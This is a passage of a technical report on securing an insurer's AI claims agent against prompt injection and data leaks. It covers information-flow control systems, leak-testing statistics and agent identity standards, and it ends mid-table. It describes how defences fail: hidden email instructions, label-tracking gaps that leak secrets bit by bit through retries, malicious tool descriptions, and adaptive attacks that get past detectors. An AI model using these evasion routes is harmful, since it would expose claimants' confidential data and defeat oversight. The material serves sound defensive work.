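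CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids much of this by having the model plan before it reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the mechanism. A privileged model sees the trusted request and writes a program to carry it out. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter tags it with its source and permitted readers. The interpreter checks a policy at each tool call.

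The insurer's program might extract the claim number from the email, fetch that claim, and send its payment date to the sender. A hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, so it cannot add a step to the program, but it can make the model return somebody else's claim number. The program would then fetch the wrong claim, and only the tag on the payment date would stop the interpreter from sending it.

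These systems assume that an honest user tells the agent what to do, but the insurer's agent takes its work from strangers' emails. The insurer therefore has to supply the trusted request itself, as a fixed instruction to answer the email. If the insurer instead passed the claimant's email to the privileged model as the user's request, CaMeL would base its plan on whatever an attacker had written.

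CaMeL also takes extra work to set up and extra tokens to run. The program has to process each tool's output before anyone has seen it, so somebody must document every output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job. The token use is a larger burden. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

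Small models struggle to write the programs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with 15 open models, most small enough to run on a single computer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 24.9 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4 per cent without the defence. With one model, 68 per cent of runs never produced a working program. An insurer that wanted to keep claim files away from outside suppliers might well choose a small model and run into this problem.

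The low attack rate does not show how much the labels contribute. *Language-Based Agent Control* compared CaMeL with its own system on 105 AgentDojo attacks, and every model resisted all of them even with the policies switched off, because keeping untrusted text away from the planning model was enough. An insurer needs tests in which the plan is correct but the data is wrong to find out whether its reader rule works.

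### FIDES: hiding data from the model

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance because the next step depends on what an email says. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without seeing the contents.

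Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model requests the emails and receives a name that refers to them. It asks an isolated model to summarise the content stored under that name, receives a second name for the summary, and passes that name to the messaging tool. An attacker's email can distort the summary but cannot change who receives it.

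If the next step depends on the content, the planner can query the isolated model for a restricted answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the planner, so the insurer might allow the planner to read it. If the planner needs more, it can read the variable itself, but its context then takes on the stricter label and the rules block more of its later actions.

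With the rules on, no attack in AgentDojo genuinely succeeded against FIDES. The benchmark counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that they were misjudged or permitted by the policy. Against an undefended agent, 152 attacks genuinely succeeded. With the rules off but data still hidden, 21 did, so hiding data alone does not provide the guarantee.

The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, is weaker than noninterference. It covers data that the agent copies or transforms before sending it out, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent asks a garage for a second quote only when a claim is under investigation, the request reveals the investigation even if its text contains nothing confidential. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because, once the agent had used a tool that might read a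 secret, noninterference would in effect forbid it from doing anything an outsider could see. Explicit secrecy also does not cover leaks through timing or the length of network messages.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences like CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o support this figure as an average. FIDES with its rules on completed about 30 percentage points fewer of the 97 tasks than an undefended agent, but the loss was 16 points on office tasks and 46 on banking tasks. The banking tasks are closer to the insurer's work, since many involve reading a document and acting on it.

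Hiding the data accounted for about 34 points of the banking loss, partly because GPT-4o confused the variable names, and the rules that block actions accounted for about 12 more. OpenAI's later o1 model handled the variables better and raised completion of travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent. The loss in completed tasks may therefore keep shrinking as models improve, except for tasks that break the policy however well the model plans.

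### Prudentia and the load on human reviewers

When a rule blocks an action, the agent can give up or ask a person to approve it. Many commercial agents already ask before every consequential action, so they make many requests. Kolluri and colleagues argue that information-flow control should get credit for reducing these requests, since a person needs to review only the actions that the rules do not clear.

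The Prudentia system adds planning to FIDES. The model has access to the labels on its data and the rule for each tool, and must justify opening a variable before opening it. It can also request that a person endorse untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. For example, if an email contains a list of ten jobs, endorsing the list means the agent has to request approval once instead of ten times, because reading an unendorsed list taints the context.

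Kolluri and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent completed without any approvals, and how many approvals it needed in total on the tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without approvals, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an agent that asks before every consequential action. Prudentia's largest reduction in approvals came with o4-mini, when it needed 19.2 on average to get through the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. With o3-mini, it needed about 17, compared with 18.8 for FIDES. Prudentia's overall completion rate with o4-mini was slightly lower than that of FIDES, at 73.2 per cent against 75.7.

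When Prudentia uses o4-mini, people approve something in roughly one of every four completed tasks. At that rate, the insurer's million tasks would require about 9,000 hours of approvals a year if each took two minutes (an invented figure), compared with 33,000 hours for checking every reply. Claims letters are different work, so the insurer would have to measure its own rate.

Kolluri and colleagues did not use human reviewers in these experiments. They counted the actions that broke a rule and assumed that a person would have approved them if the task was harmless and stopped them if it was an attack. But the paper also cites research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts begin approving them without reading. Fewer prompts should reduce this fatigue, but each endorsement also has greater consequences. A clerk who endorses an email without noticing an attacker's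 instruction in white text at the bottom has told the agent to trust that instruction for the rest of the task.

In Prudentia, software decides when approval is necessary, so an attacker cannot persuade the agent to skip it. The attacker may still influence what the reviewer sees. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest that it show each piece of data's source and label. They also chose not to let people declassify confidential data in advance, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient and purpose. For the same reason, an insurer's reviewer should approve a specific letter to a specific person.

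### LLMbda and the gaps in CaMeL

A system that tracks labels can also track them incorrectly. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two such mistakes in CaMeL.

One of them concerns steps that a program skips. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the claim is not under investigation. When the program makes that change, CaMeL marks the flag as secret, because the change depended on a secret. But if the claim is under investigation, the program skips the change, and a monitor that watches only the steps a program takes does not relabel the flag. The flag stays "yes" and public, so a later step that emails an outsider whenever the flag is "yes" passes the policy check, and the email reveals the investigation.

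The other gap lies outside the interpreter. When a program fails or breaks a policy, ordinary code restarts the process and prompts the model to try again. CaMeL's labels don't cover this code. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit, and an attacker could arrange a series of attempts that leaks the entire secret. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back to the model, but Garby and colleagues note that this gives no formal guarantee.

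Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. It stops a program that tries to change something public based on a secret. Retries happen inside the language, so the labels cover them too. The agent they built with it tests its program on artificial data and runs it on real data only after it works.

They proved that every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a task, satisfies a form of noninterference. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and the theorem applies to the same interpreter that calls the model. They know of no other agent software with such a proof.

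The theorem makes an exception for whether a program finishes, and it limits how much this exception can reveal. Let d₀ be the probability that the program fails to finish with one secret, and d₁ the probability with another. Then

difference between the visible results ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2

The difference is 0 if both secrets produce every result with the same probability, and 1 if they have no results in common. If the program always finishes, nothing leaks. A program that LLMbda stops for breaking a policy counts as unfinished, so frequent blocking weakens the guarantee. The limit covers only a single run, so it does not rule out the thirty-email attack on an account number.

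Garby and colleagues tested their agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, running 144 combinations of task and attack three times with each of three models. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of these 1,296 runs. In 97 of the combinations, though, the attack needed a tool that the agent's program would never have called, so planning in advance would have been enough to defeat it. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both failures.

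Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2, under the same attack on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. To do the task, the agent's program had to endorse the file as trusted, and it then paid the attacker. The labels worked correctly, because the user had told the agent to do what the file said. The CaMeL paper reports the same case and puts it outside what the system was meant to stop.

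Preventing the agent from endorsing data stops the attack, but it also reduces the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, from 75 to 62.5 per cent with one model and from 64.6 to 54.2 per cent with another. For the insurer, the equivalent is a clerk who tells the agent to pay the invoice in a garage's email. Checking the bank details against those on record for that garage would protect the payment better than any label on the email.

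LLMbda's agent completed between 64.6 and 75 per cent of the banking tasks with its labels always on. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, CaMeL completed 37.5 per cent with its policies on and about 70 per cent with them off. LLMbda's advantage comes partly from endorsement, and the researchers implemented only some of CaMeL's policies.

| System | How it limits the agent | Guarantee | Measured cost |
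|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Writes a program before reading untrusted data; checks tagged values at each tool call | No formal proof; two known gaps | Nearly three times the tokens; 37.5% of banking tasks completed with policies on |
| FIDES | Hides restricted data in variables; checks labels at each tool call | Covers direct flows of data, but not inferences from the agent's choices | About 30 points of task completion with GPT-4o |
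| Prudentia | FIDES, with a model that knows the rules and can ask for endorsement | Same as FIDES, if people approve correctly | About 19 approvals over 97 tasks with o4-mini |
| LLMbda | Runs every step in a language that labels all values | Machine-checked noninterference, except for whether a program finishes | An unfamiliar language; tested on 16 banking tasks only |

### What the guarantees assume

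All these guarantees hold only if someone else has labelled the data correctly. AgentDojo's data had no labels, so Costa and colleagues inferred who could read each email from its sender and recipients. The insurer's claim files are harder to label because they mix information the claimant may see with investigators' notes that she may not. If one label covers a whole file and allows her to read it, the agent may send her the notes without breaking the reader rule. If that label excludes her, the agent cannot tell her anything. The notes need their own label, and the database tool has to keep them separate from the rest of the file.

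*SPA* (2026) notes that writing a separate policy for each tool is more expressive but makes the guarantee depend on every policy being correct and complete. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a system that has the model write the policies, and 676 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, with at least one success on 14 of the 15 models. Their own system, CapLite, uses fixed rules to derive a policy from the tools' descriptions, and accepts only recipients and amounts that the user's request states exactly. No attack on CapLite succeeded, but it completed only 28.1 per cent of ordinary tasks.

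The proofs also assume that the tools can be trusted. *APPA* (2026), which treats the model as entirely untrustworthy, still excludes faulty external tools from its guarantee. Inspecting a tool before installing it is not always enough. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an add-on whose code simply sends whatever message the model composes. The harmless version has a description instructing the model to use a fixed template, while the malicious version's description instructs it to include a password. Both versions have the same code, so checking the code would not distinguish them. They conclude that the check should happen immediately before the tool runs, when the actual message exists.

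PACE also shows why a buyer should ask which configuration a proof covers. Its guarantee holds only if the final action complies with every separation the software has imposed. But the configuration used in the experiments could restore an action after blocking it, which the guarantee does not allow for. An insurer that read the theorem and the test results together might wrongly think both described the same system.

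Where people approve exceptions, the guarantee also depends on their judgment. If a clerk approves a letter to the wrong claimant, the software will send it.

### Leak routes that remain

Information-flow control deals well with several of the ways data leaked from earlier systems. It stops an injected instruction from sending one claimant's file to another, whatever encoding the model uses. In principle it also stops a seemingly harmless answer from carrying a trace of a secret, because the answer keeps the labels of everything the model has read. The insurer loses that protection if it relaxes the labels based on what an answer appears to contain. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model can release an answer after judging it unrelated to the protected records. That model might well release a list of random numbers that hints at a claimant's account number by omitting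 it.

Secrets in the agent's standing instructions pose a related problem. Costa and colleagues' system treats those instructions as public by default, so it would not restrict an account number placed there.

The reader rule also doesn't prevent inappropriate sharing with people who are allowed to read the data, because the label doesn't record whether a disclosure suits its purpose. If the claimant's husband is entitled to see the repair costs on a shared policy, the rule will let the agent send them to him in a letter he had no reason to receive.

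The model's supplier still receives every file that the agent opens. FIDES assumes that no adversary can observe what passes between the agent and the model, and its quarantined model must be given the confidential text, just as an ordinary model must.

Delays can still give an investigation away as well, since neither FIDES nor APPA covers timing.

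## Testing for leaks and stating the remaining risk

No proof rules out leaks caused by the model's misjudgments or by wrong labels, so the insurer has to run the agent on many tasks and count the leaks. If it finds none, it can still calculate how high the true leak rate could be.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose every task leaks with the same probability p, and the result of one task has no bearing on the next. The chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which such a lucky run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

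(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above this limit, the chance of seeing at least one leak in the tests would have been more than 95 per cent. By the same calculation, 60 clean replies could not rule out a leak rate of almost 5 per cent.

If 10,000 tests produce no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.03 per cent, or up to 300 leaks a year in the insurer's million tasks. Showing that the agent meets the insurer's target of one leak in 100,000 tasks (an invented figure) would take 300,000 tests without a leak. Supporting a claim of at most one leak a year would take about three million, as many tasks as the agent handles in three years. If clerks took two minutes to check each reply (also an invented figure), checking all three million would take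 100,000 hours.

A single leak makes the claim harder to support, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. One leak in 10,000 tests is therefore consistent with up to about 470 leaks a year. A good agent can also fail the test by chance. An agent that leaks once in a million tasks, ten times better than the target, would still have about a one-in-four chance of leaking at least once in 300,000 tests.

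Littlewood and Strigini set out the classic argument about these limits in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). For systems such as aircraft controls, the requirement can be one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is too long to test. They calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run for a time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. They also considered other evidence, including good development practice and formal proof, and concluded that it could not establish such high reliability. The insurer's target is far less extreme, but by the same reasoning a million clean tests would give the insurer only about an even chance of a year without leaks.

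### When the formula does not apply

The tests have to be independent. If the insurer runs 100 emails through the agent 100 times each, it gets 10,000 results from only 100 situations. If a leak depends mainly on the email, the limit is nearer 3 per cent than 0.03 per cent.

The test emails also have to resemble the real work. A random sample of last year's emails resembles it fairly well until the insurer launches a new product or a storm brings in thousands of unusual claims. However, real emails contain real diagnoses, so testing with them exposes the data to more people and systems. Invented emails avoid this problem but may leave out the odd cases that cause leaks.

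The check has to recognise a leak when one occurs. If it catches only a fraction d of leaks, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If the check misses half of all leaks, 10,000 apparently clean tests are still consistent with 600 leaks a year. The insurer can estimate d, the share of leaks the check finds, by planting known leaks among the replies and counting how many are found. This estimate covers only the kinds of leak the insurer has thought to plant.

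The assessment also has to include every test run, even the failed ones. An agent that leaks on average three times in 10,000 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of completing a 10,000-task test without a leak. If the insurer keeps rewording the agent's instructions without reducing the leak rate, and retests it each time, the chance of at least one clean run passes 50 per cent by the fourteenth attempt. An auditor who sees only that clean run would be misled.

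### Defining a leak and a control

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a unique made-up code, known as a canary, as the secret, instead of having language models judge each message as *AgentPrivArena* does. In its confidentiality test, a user asks about one customer's documents. The model also receives another customer's confidential note containing the canary, and a comment telling it to reveal the code. If the code appears in the answer, the agent has leaked.

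Each attack has a paired control with the same question and the same permitted document, but without the canary or the hidden comment. The score subtracts one rate from the other:

advantage = leak rate under attack − leak rate in the controls

The controls also show whether the agent still does useful work, since an agent that refused every request would never leak but would do badly on the controls.

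Alpay and Alpay also recorded whether the canary was still in the text when it reached the model. They ran 16 confidentiality attacks against each defence, eight on each of two very small language models. The canary leaked in three attacks with no defence, and in nine when they put markers around the untrusted text and told the model to treat it as data. It leaked in none of the attacks when software removed the other customer's note before the model saw it.

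A test can also find no leaks only because the model happened to resist the attacks. In a separate test, a document ended with an instruction to print a code. The undefended models had this instruction in their input in all 16 attacks and never followed it, but a new model or a better-worded attack could change that result. Removing the secret from the model's input gives stronger assurance, because the model could then leak the code only by guessing it.

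The samples are small, so even after 16 attacks without a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 17 per cent. The strongest combination of defences stopped all 48 attacks across the benchmark's three tests, which leaves a limit of about 6 per cent. These limits assume that the 48 attacks are a fair sample, but they are variations on a few templates. Searching for an exact code also misses paraphrases and the indirect traces that Fairoze and colleagues decoded from harmless answers.

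The insurer could adapt the method by inventing claimants, each with a distinctive diagnosis and account number, and having software search every outgoing message for those details. Automating the search makes hundreds of thousands of tests practical. The insurer should also add a second control in which the confidential file is present but nobody attacks. The controls in *AgentSecBench* contain no secret, so they cannot show how often an agent discloses one by mistake.

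### Attackers who try again

The 3/n limit describes ordinary correspondence. An attacker chooses the emails, and can send as many as the insurer will accept. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. Attackers can automate these attempts, and those who learn from each reply will usually need fewer.

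Published results do not follow this formula closely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older Anthropic model on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100.

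The likely reason is that 4.7 per cent is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose half of all attempts succeed in one scenario out of ten, and none succeed in the other nine. On average, an attacker then has a 5 per cent chance of success with one attempt, but only a 10 per cent chance with 100. So the insurer cannot calculate the risk from many attempts using the figure for one. It has to measure that risk, and find out whether its own agent is one of the easy targets.

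### Attacks designed for the defence

Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their attack in response. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

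In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write a better version. In one variant, a language model rewrote the most promising attempts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model on the scores. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

Two of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. One marks off trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The standard attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the standard attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time on the same benchmark and the adaptive search 96 per cent.

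Detectors that scan for injected instructions did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent. One successful message claimed that company policy required every calendar change to be logged by deleting a certain file. This resembles a routine office instruction, so a detector strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate messages.

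The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected set of scenarios, while the human attackers as a group succeeded in all of them. An insurer that tests only with software could therefore miss attacks that people would find.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, for the detectors, access to the confidence scores. An outsider emailing the insurer would see much less. But security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows the design, because designs leak, and computing power also gets cheaper. The study did not test information-flow control. All 12 defences try to make the model resist attacks or to detect them, whereas a reader rule blocks the message even after an attack has worked. That difference is the main reason to give weight to the near-zero AgentDojo results of flow-controlled agents.

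### Public contests and system cards

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a public contest in which people hid instructions in the material that AI agents read. Gray Swan designed the contest with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. To win, an attacker had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

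Gray Swan now uses attacks from these contests as a benchmark, and AI companies quote the results in system cards, the reports they publish about a model's tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July figures for Claude Opus 5. Attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for the previous version, Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on.

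The figures for different attempt counts and settings belong side by side:

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
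| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | – | 57.1% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | – | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |

Newer models clearly resist these attacks better, but the table can't reliably rank them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scores 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's, presumably because the two companies used different sets of attacks or different settings. The results therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra.

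An agent's resistance to attack depends as much on the setting as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts usually succeeded. Neither setting is much like answering claims letters, so the insurer can use these results to choose a model but needs its own attack tests to judge the agent.

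A company's internal figures need extra care. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of hidden-instruction attacks from GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, compared with 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts the failure rate about eighteenfold, whereas the failure rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan attacks fell only about threefold. The measures differ, but another reason to expect a gap is that the model was trained against the attacker that tests it. OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra.

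A test in which no attack succeeds also has limits. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3 per cent of similar ones could still be vulnerable. But the testers chose the scenarios, so even that limit may not hold for new attacks.

OpenAI also looked for leaks caused by the model's own mistakes. Its testers put agents into realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, though every task could be done safely. In these deliberately difficult tests, Astra sent data to the wrong place 4.3 per cent of the time. A policy telling it when to ask the user for approval left the rate almost unchanged, at 4.5 per cent. The same policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent. An insurer that relies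 on the model to ask before sending confidential data should therefore test separately whether it does.

### When two safeguards multiply

Alpay and Alpay give a formula for the risk that remains when software checks the model's requests. If attacks make the model request a forbidden action with probability a, and the check misses at most a fraction r of these requests, then

chance that the action goes ahead ≤ r × a

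Suppose 2 per cent of attack emails cause the model to make a bad request, and the check misses one bad request in 100 (both figures are invented). One attack email in 5,000 would then cause a leak.

This holds only if r describes the requests that attackers bring about. If the check is another language model, an attacker can search for a message that fools both the agent and the check, and r may rise towards 1. Nasr and colleagues' attacks got through even when several detectors worked together. An attacker can't fool an exact rule this way, because nothing written in an email changes how the gateway compares two addresses. For leaks to other addresses, r is zero as long as the code works and the address on record is genuine, but r is 1 for leaks in the wording of a letter, which the rule doesn't check.

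### Writing the residual-risk statement

The insurer can now state the remaining risk in a form that an auditor can check. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating companies' agents, starts by defining the agent's boundary: its permitted and prohibited tasks, its data and tools, its users, and the systems it depends on. The insurer's statement starts there too, because a test result means little if nobody can tell which system it describes. The rest sets out the evidence and its limits. All the entries below are invented.

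| Item | Entry for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| System | Agent release 4.2, with the exact versions of the model, standing instructions, tools, data labels and gateway rules |
| Task and data | Replies to claimants' emails about motor and health claims; no payments |
| Ordinary-use tests | 300,000 tasks modelled on a random sample of recent emails, with invented claimants; no leaks found |
| Quality of the check | Found 450 of 500 planted leaks |
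| Limit in ordinary use | About 11 leaks per million tasks, at 95 per cent confidence |
| Attack tests | Six testers who knew the design made 5,000 attempts in 40 scenarios; the model obeyed in nine scenarios, but no secret left by email |
| Limit under attack | No rate claimed |
| Earlier runs | Releases 4.0 and 4.1 failed, with three leaks and one |
| Not covered | Timing, indirect traces in wording, and leaks at the model's supplier |
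| Expiry | Any change to the system or its data sources, a relevant new attack, or 90 days |
| Risk owner | The head of claims, who accepts the remaining risk in writing |

The ordinary-use limit is 3/(300,000 × 0.9), or about 11 in a million, which allows for leaks the check misses. The insurer's target allowed ten leaks a year, so this agent falls just short of it even though the tests found no leaks. About 34,000 more tests with no leaks found would bring it within the target. The insurer could instead raise the target, but the risk owner would then have to accept the higher figure openly.

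The statement gives no rate for attacks because the 5,000 attempts are not a random sample of what attackers will do. Applying 3/n would give a limit of 0.06 per cent per attempt, but it would apply only to people who attack exactly as these testers did. It is more useful to record what the testers knew, how long they had and how far they got. They often controlled the model, so the insurer depends on the gateway and the reader rule to keep the data in.

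Expiry matters because even a small change to the agent can make the results of a large test out of date. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) is dated 24 July, and by 1 September the company had published another for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026). If the supplier replaces the model behind the insurer's agent, the 300,000 results will be for an agent no longer in use. The insurer's contract should therefore fix the model version or require notice of a change. Adding a data source can matter just as much, for example if it brings investigators' notes into a file that previously had none.

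An auditor can test the statement without repeating all the work by comparing the recorded versions with those in use, recalculating the limit, and rerunning a random selection of the tests. The log of test runs should include the failed releases. The auditor can also plant leaks that the insurer has not seen. If the check found only half of these, the limit would rise from 11 leaks a year to 20.

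## Identifying the agent and keeping an audit record

The insurer's tests cannot rule out about 11 leaks a year, even when nobody attacks its agent. If a claimant complains that a letter disclosed something it should not have, an investigator has to find out which agent wrote the letter, on whose authority, and whether the agent broke a rule. The investigator can use only what the insurer's systems recorded at the time.

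### Borrowed logins

The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it an employee's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains standards for signing in to online services, told NIST that this is equivalent to giving another person your password. The agent's actions then look the same as the employee's in every log, so an investigator cannot tell which of them acted. Members of the group behind the submission reported that private equity firms had connected AI assistants to their email and document systems this way.

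Suppose a clerk, Dana, lends her login to an AI claims agent, and another claimant's file goes out by email. The log contains only Dana's name, so the insurer can't tell from it whether she sent the file herself, told the agent to send it, or didn't know about it. The agent can also open every claim that Dana can, and the insurer can't revoke the agent's access without locking her out.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against long-lived API keys, which are fixed strings that let one program use another. Anyone with a copy of such a key can use it, often to access a whole service. Companies tend to leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where agents can read them.

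### SPIFFE and OAuth token exchange

Existing standards cover much of what the insurer needs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) identifies the program making a request, and OAuth establishes what that program may do.

With SPIFFE, the agent doesn't need a stored password. When it starts, an identity program on the same computer checks facts that the agent cannot easily fake, such as which account it runs under and which software package it came from. If these match an entry in the insurer's register, the identity program gives the agent a private key and a matching certificate that contains the agent's name. The certificate expires after a short time, often an hour, and the identity program keeps replacing it. The agent proves its identity by signing data with the private key, which it never has to send to anyone.

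OAuth lets people give an app limited access to their data, such as their calendar, without giving it their password. The app receives a token that grants this access. OAuth is also the main way to authorise agents that use the Model Context Protocol, according to the February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues at NIST.

An OAuth extension called token exchange lets a program trade one token for a narrower one. Suppose Dana asks the agent to answer a question about claim 4471 (all details are invented):

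1. Dana signs in, and the insurer's authorisation server issues a token for her account.
2. The agent's software sends the server Dana's token and its own credential, and asks to read the payment details of claim 4471.
3. The server checks that Dana may read the claim and that the agent may act for her. It then issues a new token that names both of them, covers only those details, works only at the claims database, and expires in five minutes.
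4. The database checks the new token, returns the payment details and logs both names.

The extension also permits "impersonation", in which the new token names only Dana. The insurer would again be unable to tell the agent's actions from Dana's, so it should configure the server to include the agent's name in the token.

| | Dana's login | The agent's own identity with a token for one task |
|---|---|---|
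| Name in the log | Dana | The claims agent, acting for Dana |
| Access | Every claim Dana can open | The payment details of claim 4471 |
| Duration | Until Dana changes her password | Five minutes |
| What a thief gains | Full use of Dana's account | At most one claim's payment details, for a few minutes |
| Stopping the agent | Locks Dana out too | Leaves Dana's account alone |

The insurer can also use another extension, DPoP, which ties a token to a private key. A thief who copies the token can't use it without that key.

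Most of the insurer's emails arrive without a clerk's involvement, so the token cannot identify a clerk such as Dana. It can instead identify the mailbox service that starts the task, and the insurer's register can list the manager responsible for that service. As with Hardy's capabilities, ordinary software rather than the model should choose the claim and request the token.

A valid certificate identifies the software around the model. That software can stay the same when the model changes, so the certificate does not show that the agent is behaving properly. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes binding a short-lived identity to verifiable claims, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checking those claims at every critical operation. An insurer that runs its own model could do this, but one that rents a model generally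 has to trust the version name the supplier reports.

### When one agent delegates to another

Authority becomes harder to trace when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the claims agent asks a booking agent, run by another company, to arrange a car repair. The booking agent contacts a garage's system, and the garage somehow receives details of the driver's injuries.

If every company uses token exchange, the token that reaches the garage can name Dana, the booking agent as the current actor, and the claims agent as an earlier actor. But under the token exchange standard, earlier actors are listed for information only. The garage's system must base its access decision on Dana and the booking agent, so it cannot refuse a request because the claims agent was involved.

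The chain is also easy to break. If the booking company uses one fixed key for all its customers, the garage's log contains only that company's name, and the insurer's log ends at the handoff. An investigator would need both companies' logs and a task number that appears in each. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one agent passes a task to another, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on. The log shows that call, but not who started the task or that the second agent picked the add-on while running.

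Authority can also grow as a task passes from one agent to another. The booking agent may have broader permissions of its own, as the more powerful ServiceNow agent did when a ticket-reading agent called on it. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents and help ensure that its scope narrows with each handoff.

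Even a complete chain only shows who had permission to act, but someone else may have caused the leak. If a hidden line in a stranger's email made the claims agent include the injuries, the tokens would name Dana and two authorised agents but not the stranger. Information-flow control labels could fill this gap if they also recorded which email or file each piece of data came from. Booth and colleagues list this kind of tracking among the areas their project may explore.

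### NIST's questions and what followed

The concept paper consists mostly of questions. It covers agents that a company runs itself and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. In the table, "non-repudiation" means evidence strong enough that nobody can plausibly deny an action afterwards.

| Topic | What NIST asked | What the insurer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
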